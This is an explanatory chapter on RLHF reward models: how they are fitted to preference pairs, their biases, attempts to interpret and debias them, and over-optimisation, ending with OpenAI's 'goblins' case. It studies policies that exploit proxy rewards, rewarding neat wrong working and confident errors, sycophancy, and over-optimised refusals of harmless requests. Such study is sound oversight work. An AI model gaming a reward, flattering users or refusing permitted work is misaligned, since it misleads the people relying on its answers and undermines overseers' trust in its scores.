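In RLHF, a reward model learns from the raters' labels and scores answers they will never read. This extends the raters' influence, but it also adds a second network that an overseer has to understand before she can say what the scores measure.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already been through pretraining, and often some post-training too. Developers swap the language model's last step, which scores every token it could write next, for one that produces a single number, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes. The network reads the prompt and the whole answer, and the new step multiplies the activations at the last token, h, by a list of weights, w:

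r = w · h

At first this number means nothing. Developers give it a meaning by fitting it to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The formula assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 makes it 95 per cent. The loss for each pair is

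L = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction and 1.31 for the same gap in the wrong direction. Training lowers the average loss with the same kind of gradient steps as pretraining, which change w and usually many of the weights that produce h.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the houseplant plan, and 73 of them prefer A, the warm one. Each label for A pushes the gap up and each label for B pushes it down. The strength of each push is the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, so the pushes balance when 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. At that point the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. (Most real pairs have only one label, so the network has to arrive at such proportions by averaging over pairs that produce similar activations.)

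Now suppose that A is an amusing answer that tells the user to resign tomorrow. Sixty raters mildly prefer it to a duller answer, while 40 prefer the duller one because they think A could do her serious harm. The fitted gap is ln(0.60/0.40), about 0.41, in favour of A. If the 60 rated A one point better and the 40 rated it ten points worse, A would be 3.4 points worse on average. But the labels don't record how strongly each rater felt, so the model would fit the same gap if all 100 had hardly cared.

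A gap in scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer over another, which can be very different from how much better that answer is. If 99 raters out of 100 prefer an answer without an obvious typo, the gap is 4.6. If only 73 notice that an answer has missed the £6 loss and choose the other one, the gap is 1.0. A trivial fault that everybody sees can lower an answer's score more than a serious one that a quarter of the raters overlook.

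The size of the gaps between the reward model's scores matters during reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies.

### What the pairs leave open

Preference labels leave out the raters' reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, argue that a model trained on such labels may pick up superficial patterns, such as favouring longer or more polite answers. The labels are also hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on Anthropic's public preference data, and all scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.

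More than one reward model could predict every label, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the houseplant prompt changes none of those gaps, so both versions fit the data equally well. This matters little for training, but it means that an answer that scores 7 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

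The problem is more serious when two qualities nearly always occur together. If answers that catch errors in business plans also tend to be longer, a reward for catching errors and a reward for length will fit the pairs about equally well. Lamparth and colleagues stress that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't settle which reward is right. As with the coin at the end of the level, someone has to supply cases where one quality appears without the other, such as a long answer that misses the £6 and a short one that finds it.

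The pairs also provide no direct evidence about answers unlike those the raters saw. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a search program to find answers that a reward model scored very highly. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", one result began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and ended "Cheers friend!", and the text in between was mostly ungrammatical. No rater had compared that answer with another, and few would probably have chosen it.

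In some ways a reward model is easier to examine than a group of raters. An engineer can have it score a million answers overnight, change one word at a time, and get the same score whenever she repeats an input. Direct preference optimisation fits the same Bradley-Terry model, so it leaves the same questions unanswered, but it has no separate scoring network for her to test.

Outsiders can do this only with reward models that developers release. When Christian and colleagues did their work in early 2025, no major company or non-profit laboratory had openly released one, although Ai2 has since done so. Nearly all the evidence below comes from small, open models, and commercial models may be better or worse.

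### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, most of them from the top 20 on a public leaderboard called RewardBench. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Because they scored every token, they found each model's highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers to that question.

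The results differed greatly, even between two models from the same developer. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

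Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety data, so the model learns to give any mention of them a low score. Their search for longer low-scoring answers fits this explanation, because it found "Jews" both as an answer for the greatest thing ever and as an answer for the worst thing ever. A model that had learned only to rate the group negatively should have given the word a high score as an answer for the worst thing ever.

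The researchers asked about the worst thing ever partly to see whether its scores would simply be the reverse of those for the best. They were not, since some answers scored well on both questions, including evasive ones such as "depends" and "impossible". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is. The effect then appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Nobody asked raters to prefer common words, and this bias probably comes from the language models the reward models were built from.

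To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices made by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things that have Wikipedia pages. The average rank correlation between people and a reward model was 0.29, which means they put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78 per cent of pairs.

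| Item | People's rank | Reward models' average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The models' rankings matched people's less closely among the 100 items people ranked lowest than among the 100 they ranked highest. Most models ranked the Holocaust, which people put last, considerably higher. If reward models are generally worse at telling bad answers apart, that is a problem for a method developers use to prevent harmful answers. Christian and colleagues wonder whether asking raters which answer is better, and never which is worse, contributes to this.

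The website's users don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. A one-word answer is also an odd thing to score, because "sex" may be appropriate in one conversation and not in another. It is unclear how much of this behaviour carries over to a language model trained against these scores. The study is stronger evidence that reward models ranked similarly on a benchmark aren't interchangeable.

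### Values from before the first label

The choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variation in how the ten reward models ranked tokens. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (such as freedom, success and ability) and "communion" (such as love, family and friendship). They used 54 versions of the question, half positive ("the greatest thing ever") and half negative ("the worst thing ever"). On the positive versions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions, as one would expect if the two model families have different value biases.

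The difference between the two model families was moderate, and in both, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in a Llama-based model.

The same difference appears in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. To measure it, the researchers asked what reward would make Gemma answer like Llama. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on its reward. One can therefore work backwards and treat the difference between two models' log probabilities as a reward. Rare tokens can produce huge differences that never affect what either model writes, so the researchers weighted each difference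 by the token's average probability, where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

In the pairing of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

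Different developers' reward models also differ in their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. When they trained on 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They used a second dataset to test different amounts of data, and compared their models with some that another group had trained.

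| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Smaller, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 or more | Largely overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | 100,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, another group's models | Over 630,000 | Still large |

The last row may be a special case, because the other group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its biases. InstructGPT's contractors produced at least 200,000 pairs, so a large developer can probably collect enough to remove a difference like the one between Llama and Gemma. But the researchers measured only two kinds of value, and removing many biases at once may take more data. They also used small models and trained them with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen.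 Full fine-tuning might have removed more of the difference.

Nobody has shown that a reward model's preference for "freedom" in one-word answers causes it to give higher scores to responses that tell someone to leave her job and sell houseplants. If it did, reading the preference pairs wouldn't reveal the cause, because training a different base model on the same pairs would produce a different reward model. When developers choose a base model, usually for its performance, they also choose some of the values in the reward.

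### Length, confidence and polish

The best-known bias in reward models is a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this bias remained in five reward models, including the top-ranked model on an updated version of RewardBench. For each of a set of school maths problems, it used a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A good reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

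None of the five reward models did. The oldest did no better than guessing when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also tested how the models treated doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. That is a bad incentive for a language model that people will rely on for advice. (InstructGPT's contractors seem to have had the opposite effect when their instructions told them to reward humility, so the direction of this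 bias isn't inevitable.)

The models also gave higher scores to answers in certain positions and to sycophantic answers, and scored text differently depending on which language model's style it resembled. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test covering seven superficial qualities, including an air of authority, assertiveness and attractive presentation. It adds a set of real comparisons in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

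Some of these qualities are easy to measure. For instance, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks. Sycophancy is much harder to measure, since a reply that agrees with the user may be right. Praise for the houseplant plan would be accurate if the plan were sound.

### When correcting one bias feeds another

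Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from inside trained reward models. For length, they ran the padded and unpadded correct answers through a model and averaged the final activations of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction, p. They then removed whatever part of an answer's activations lay along that direction before calculating the score:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

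The method reduced biases involving length, expressed doubt and position without much effect on general accuracy. Reward models still scored a direct answer above a hedged version when they could already identify the right answer, but they scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't. The method had limited effect on sycophancy and on sensitivity to other models' styles, which no single direction seems to capture.

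A correction to the reward can fix the intended problem and still make the model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers got shorter, as intended. They also expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty had caused the change.

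Length, confidence and quality are correlated in the data, and when a developer reduces the reward for one shortcut, training can shift the model toward another. This is called reward bias substitution. For example, a penalty for length might remove the paragraph of the houseplant answer that works through the costs and leave the confident praise.

Developers usually check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on such a set can show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the developer knew the true quality of every answer. The replacement appears only in the answers the trained policy produces, which differ from those in the set. Testing for more biases doesn't help if the answers still don't come from that policy.

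They propose using the corrected reward model, either to train a policy or to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring several qualities of the result along with its correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had worked, though some may have. The extra check is practical, at least when the reward model only picks among answers, but someone has to decide which qualities to track, and a bias can still shift to a quality that nobody chose to track.

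### Explanations that should predict the next score

If a developer knew why an answer got its score, she could look for biases without first guessing what they are. But plausible explanations are easy to write after the fact, so they should be tested on new answers. The claim that a reward model favours answers with worked calculations, for example, should help an overseer predict which of two new answers will score higher.

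One approach is to build the explanation into the reward model by having it score named dimensions, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and combine them. An overseer can then see that an answer did well because it scored high for accuracy. This breakdown holds for any new answer, but it explains only how the separate scores are combined. How the network produces each one is as unexplained as the single score was. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the one-word study, scores several dimensions, and its highest-scoring answer for the greatest thing, person or concept ever was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book from 1979.

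Oprea and Bâra instead add measurements that don't depend on the reward model's own judgment: length, toxicity, whether the answer is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. The score becomes

r = (text score) + (weighted measurements) + (interactions between text and measurements)

The best result with these additions was 0.84 on their measure of how well a model predicts raters' choices. An overseer has the advantage of being able to calculate the four measurements for a new answer herself. However, the measurements had little effect individually and mattered mainly through interactions, so she still couldn't work out the score from them. Also, if raters tend to choose longer answers for bad reasons, a model that takes length into account will predict their choices more accurately but repeat their mistake.

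Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to name, suit reward models well because the final step is so simple. If h is approximately a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity fᵢ, then

r = w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function, then uses these contributions to produce a scorecard for it. It trains the autoencoder to be especially accurate about the part of the activations that affects the score. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety and keeps those rated most relevant.

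The sum can come close to the right score for a new answer, but computing it requires the features' activations, which come from running the network. An overseer reads the features' names, and a name may be a poor guide to when its feature is active. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports one feature that responded clearly to mathematical notation. Another responded to words such as "think", "formula" and "must", but also to common function words, so its interpretation was only suggestive. The paper doesn't claim that either feature causes the reasoning it is associated with. A fair test would be whether someone given the names, but not the activations, can predict which of two new answers scores higher.

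He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to write explanations in ordinary sentences and check them by editing answers:

1. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers, and is told which one the reward model scored higher.
2. It proposes short explanations, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."
3. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
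4. The reward model scores the edited answers. If the first score rises and the second falls, the explanation passes.
5. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like those that passed.

In one example, the prompt was a question about why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and included the claim that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, even though the false claim remained.

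In a more troubling example, the reward model scored two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer gave 4 with no working, and the other gave 24 after a neat series of wrong steps. The second answer scored higher, and removing its step-by-step explanation lowered its score by 3.6. This result is useful to an overseer because it shows that the model can reward the appearance of working. An answer about the houseplant plan might similarly score higher for including a tidy table of costs, even if the table never subtracts £20 from £26.

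He and colleagues tested their explainers on 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. The ranges in this table cover explainers built on three different language models.

| Reward model | Both edits moved the score as predicted | Same test, explanations by GPT-4o | A judge could pick the higher-scoring answer from the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
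| FsfairX | 44–48% | 36% | 89–92% |
| Skywork | 38–41% | 35% | 82–86% |
| RM-Mistral | 43–45% | 38% | 87–88% |

The impressive results in the last column come from answers the explainer had already seen, not new ones. The explainer knew which of two answers scored higher, and the judge, another language model, used the explanation to choose between the same two. An explanation can therefore pass by describing any visible difference between them. For example, if only the higher-scoring answer mentioned Paris, "mentions Paris" would do very well.

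The editing test is closer to what an overseer needs, because the edited answers are new and the explanation has to predict which way their scores will move. More than half of the explanations failed it. About 25 per cent would pass if each edit moved the score up or down at random, so the explainers do identify something that affects the score. But the test counts any movement in the right direction, however small, and the edited answers are close copies of the originals. It would be harder to predict which of two unrelated answers to a new prompt would score higher.

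The explanations can still be useful for finding biases. From cases where the reward model had disagreed with people, He and colleagues collected explanations that passed the editing test. They then wrote training pairs in which the worse answer showed the suspect behaviour, and trained the reward models on a mixture of these and ordinary pairs. On a benchmark of reward hacking, RM-Mistral improved from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Adding the same amount of ordinary preference data instead brought it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having more data. These results also come from fixed sets of answers, and according to Lamparth and colleagues' proof, such results cannot show whether a bias has moved.

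He and colleagues combined many explanations into 15 general tendencies of RM-Mistral, which included favouring direct answers with little extra commentary, favouring broader context, and sometimes favouring added bulk with little new information. All of these may be true in different cases. But an overseer comparing a short, blunt reply to the houseplant plan with a long, friendly one could find a reason on the list to expect either to score higher, and she would have to run the reward model to find out which did.

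## What reinforcement learning does with the reward

A reward model's scores affect the language model only when reinforcement learning uses them to adjust its weights. This takes hundreds or thousands of small updates, and by the end, a slight difference in score can determine how the language model usually writes.

### One update

Methods differ in detail, but an update usually goes like this:

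1. The training program picks a batch of prompts and has the policy write one or more answers to each.
2. A grader, such as the reward model, scores every answer.
3. The program lowers the score of answers that the policy now favours more than the reference model did.
4. It compares the result with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the policy normally scores on that prompt.
5. It adjusts the weights so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.

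The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO also limits the size of each update. For InstructGPT, once a token's probability had moved by 20 per cent in the rewarded direction, moving it more did not improve the training objective further.

Suppose four answers to the houseplant plan score 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the baseline is their average, 2. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. If the first answer praised the plan, set out its points in a table and compared the business to a seedling, all three features become more likely, because the score applies to the whole answer rather than to particular words. Over many prompts, these changes tend to cancel out for a feature unrelated to the score, since it appears in bad answers as often as in good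 ones, but they add up for a feature that goes with even slightly higher scores, whatever the reason.

The policy also learns only from the answers it writes during training. If it mentions the £6 loss in one of every 10,000 answers and the program samples eight, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of them mentions the loss. Even a reward model that is excellent at recognising such answers would then have none to reward.

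### The objective and its solution

Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference model, as the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows when the policy assigns more probability to answers that the reference model rarely produces. β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence.

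This problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis of reward biases:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the reference model's answers contain some verbal habit, such as comparing businesses to seedlings, and that the habit earns an extra 0.5 of reward but changes nothing else. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of those answers by exp(5), or about 148. The 1 per cent becomes 1.48, the other 99 per cent stays at 0.99, and the habit's new share is

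1.48/(1.48 + 0.99) ≈ 60 per cent

In a reward model fitted to preference pairs, a reward gap of 0.5 means that about 62 in 100 raters would choose the answer with the habit. Reinforcement learning on this mild preference has made a once-rare habit appear in most of the model's answers.

The share stops at 60 per cent because of the penalty. Going from there to 100 per cent would add 0.20 to the average reward but cost another 0.25 in divergence. The outcome depends heavily on β:

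| β | Factor applied to answers with the habit | Share of answers with the habit at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, since only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore produce different policies. An overseer who knows the reward model but not β can't tell whether a bias in the scores will have little effect on the model's answers or become its normal style.

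The same calculation applies to good behaviour. If the reference model catches the houseplant plan's loss in one answer out of 10,000, an extra 0.5 of reward at β = 0.1 raises that to about 1.5 per cent. The same extra reward raises the seedling comparison to 60 per cent, because it started at one answer in 100.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's habits, good or bad. If supervised fine-tuning taught the reference model to open with praise, dropping the praise increases the penalty. Divergence is also a poor way to detect rare changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. For example, if a behaviour goes from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of the policy's responses to one prompt in 10,000, the divergence on that prompt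 is 4.6, but the average over all prompts rises by less than 0.0005.

Ouyang and colleagues found that, despite the penalty, their early RLHF models got worse at some public language tests, including one of reading comprehension. They fixed much of this by adding another term to the objective, which also trained the policy on ordinary pretraining text, using eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes.

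### Real training stops short of the optimum

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran perfectly and for long enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how close training gets to that point. They trained a small Qwen model with β = 0.005, changed the reward model partway through, and recorded how much the policy's formatting and length responded. The theory predicts a response proportional to 1/β, which is 200. After 200 more updates, the measured figures were between 41 and 49, less than a quarter of the predicted value.

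Longer runs, with 400 updates at each of three values of β, got further, but the response levelled off at about half of what the theory predicts. The penalty barely affected how fast the policy moved at first, but it did affect where it settled. So in a short run, when the developer stops may matter more than β. The researchers suspect that the optimisation itself acts like an extra penalty, although they found this after increasing the reward for formatting and not after reducing it.

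If training on the seedling habit also behaved as though β were twice its stated value, the habit would reach 11 per cent instead of 60. That is still eleven times its original rate, and a regular user would notice it.

### How few episodes a person judges

In the experiments that popularised RLHF, people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned several tasks about as well as they did with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

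The timing of human feedback affected what the agent learned. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. An agent playing Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going in endless identical rallies. Because the comparisons came from early play, the reward model learned only part of what the game rewards. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

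Language model training moved closer to the arrangement that failed in Pong. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt, in batches of 512. That makes 500 updates, and no human label went into any of them. The contractors had done their ranking beforehand, mostly on answers from the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from, with some from policies already trained this way. (Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and training a new reward model on them.)

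The contractors had ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,207 prompts, or between about 130,000 and 300,000 answers in total, which is similar to the number of training episodes. But the answers produced in training were different from the ones they had ranked, and the later an episode came in training, the less its answer had to resemble anything a contractor had seen.

At this scale, people could have read and judged every answer, but the reward model saved time and money. InstructGPT's answers could be no longer than 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. At 250 words a minute, reading 256,000 answers of that length would take 12,800 hours, which is two months' work for 40 people. Judging them properly would take longer, and the training program would have had to wait for people to judge each batch of 512 answers before it could continue.

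### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' judgment, so pushing its score up eventually stops improving the answers and can then make them worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model, as he writes in his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*.

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would require many new ratings, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

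They described the gold score with two simple formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted to each case:

- For reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b log d).
- For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, gold score = d(a − bd).

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at distance d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it loses all its improvement at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold at very small distances.

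The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the preferred one, so the labels contained none of the careless mistakes that human raters make. The policies still over-optimised, so perfectly consistent raters would not remove the problem, because some of it comes from learning a scoring rule from a limited set of examples. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, though extra data made little difference below about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at nearly the same distance.

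Random error in the reward model can explain why quality rises more slowly than the score. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and the noise vary by the same amount. Selecting answers with high scores then selects equally for quality and for noise, so when the score rises by 2, quality rises by 1 on average. But this kind of error would never make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues infer that something else must cause the decline, such as a reward model whose errors get larger or more systematic as the answers become more unusual.

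Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy nearer its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, and Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to the training settings. On either view, developers still need to know when to stop training, and they can't work that out from the reward model's score.

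Lambert describes a check that needs no gold model. In a 2022 experiment at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that model stopped carrying over to the other. A developer can use this check to catch errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not mistakes that raters make in both halves.

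Some over-optimisation is easy to see in hindsight. Lambert gives the example of chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. He cautions against blaming RLHF alone, since system prompts and the developers' guidelines for collecting data also affected how readily those models refused.

### Newer tests of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues' models are now old, but later experiments show the same divergence between score and quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a proxy reward model built from 3,000 preference pairs. They used the average of two stronger reward models as the gold standard. After 600 updates, the difference between proxy and gold scores, which they call "rent", was about 0.7 standard deviations. By then, a typical answer contained about 16 headings or bold phrases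 and 15 list markers.

Their main question was whether a developer could predict what a change to the reward model would do before spending money on training. They took several answers to each prompt from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and used

change in a feature ≈ κ × covariance(feature, change in reward)

For example, the covariance is positive if answers with more headings gain more from the change than other answers to the same prompt. The constant κ depends on β and the length of training. The researchers then built eight altered reward models that gave different rewards for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, and wrote down their forecasts before training began.

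In two of the eight cases, the policy's answers grew until many of them hit the length limit (30 per cent in one case and 48 per cent in the other), and the researchers excluded both under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and it explained 82 per cent of the variation in headings, lists and length. The method is useful for oversight because it needs only a sample of answers and two sets of scores.

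Quality was harder to predict. After 20 to 30 updates, the forecast ranked the six altered reward models almost perfectly by how much rent they produced. By 160 to 200 updates the order had largely reversed, so a developer who picked the apparent winner of a short trial would probably have chosen badly. The order did hold for three realistic upgrades, where the researchers replaced the proxy with a reward model trained on more data. All three reduced rent and improved the gold score over the first 20 to 30 updates.

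The seedling example shows one reason early forecasts can go wrong. When only 1 per cent of answers have the habit, the covariance is tiny, so the forecast is a rise to about 6 per cent at the optimum. The full formula gives 60 per cent, because the covariance grows as the habit spreads and more prompts have some answers with it and some without.

Checking some of the answers during training may help. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares audits in which a stronger reward model judges a fraction of the policy's answers and penalises bad ones. When the average penalty was the same, frequent mild audits improved quality as rated by other models, while rare severe ones barely affected it. Two popular remedies, a length penalty and a combination of reward models from different families, left quality lower than no audit. Because the auditors were models, this doesn't establish how well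 people would do, but it suggests that a limited budget for careful judgment is more effective when a developer spreads it thinly over training.

### The goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gave an unusually detailed account of a small reward bias in a commercial model. ChatGPT had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 per cent. The increases didn't look very alarming at the time, and nobody found the cause until a few months later.

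References to creatures rose again with GPT-5.4. This time the investigators noticed that the references were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore nearly 80 times more common per response with the Nerdy personality than without it.

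The prompt partly explained the habit, but not why it kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. Nobody had asked for goblins, but the grader presumably scored them as playful.

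The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. According to the formula for the best policy, which treats each prompt separately, it should have changed nothing elsewhere. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, and OpenAI found that mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt. The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

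OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees testing it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning creatures, which suppressed the habit in that product but didn't remove it from the weights.

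This account comes from OpenAI, which describes the evidence for the spread as suggestive and reports no experiment retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Still, the explanation fits the figures well and requires only a small bias. According to the formula, an extra reward of 0.1 at β = 0.1 makes a habit that starts out rare about 170 per cent more common.

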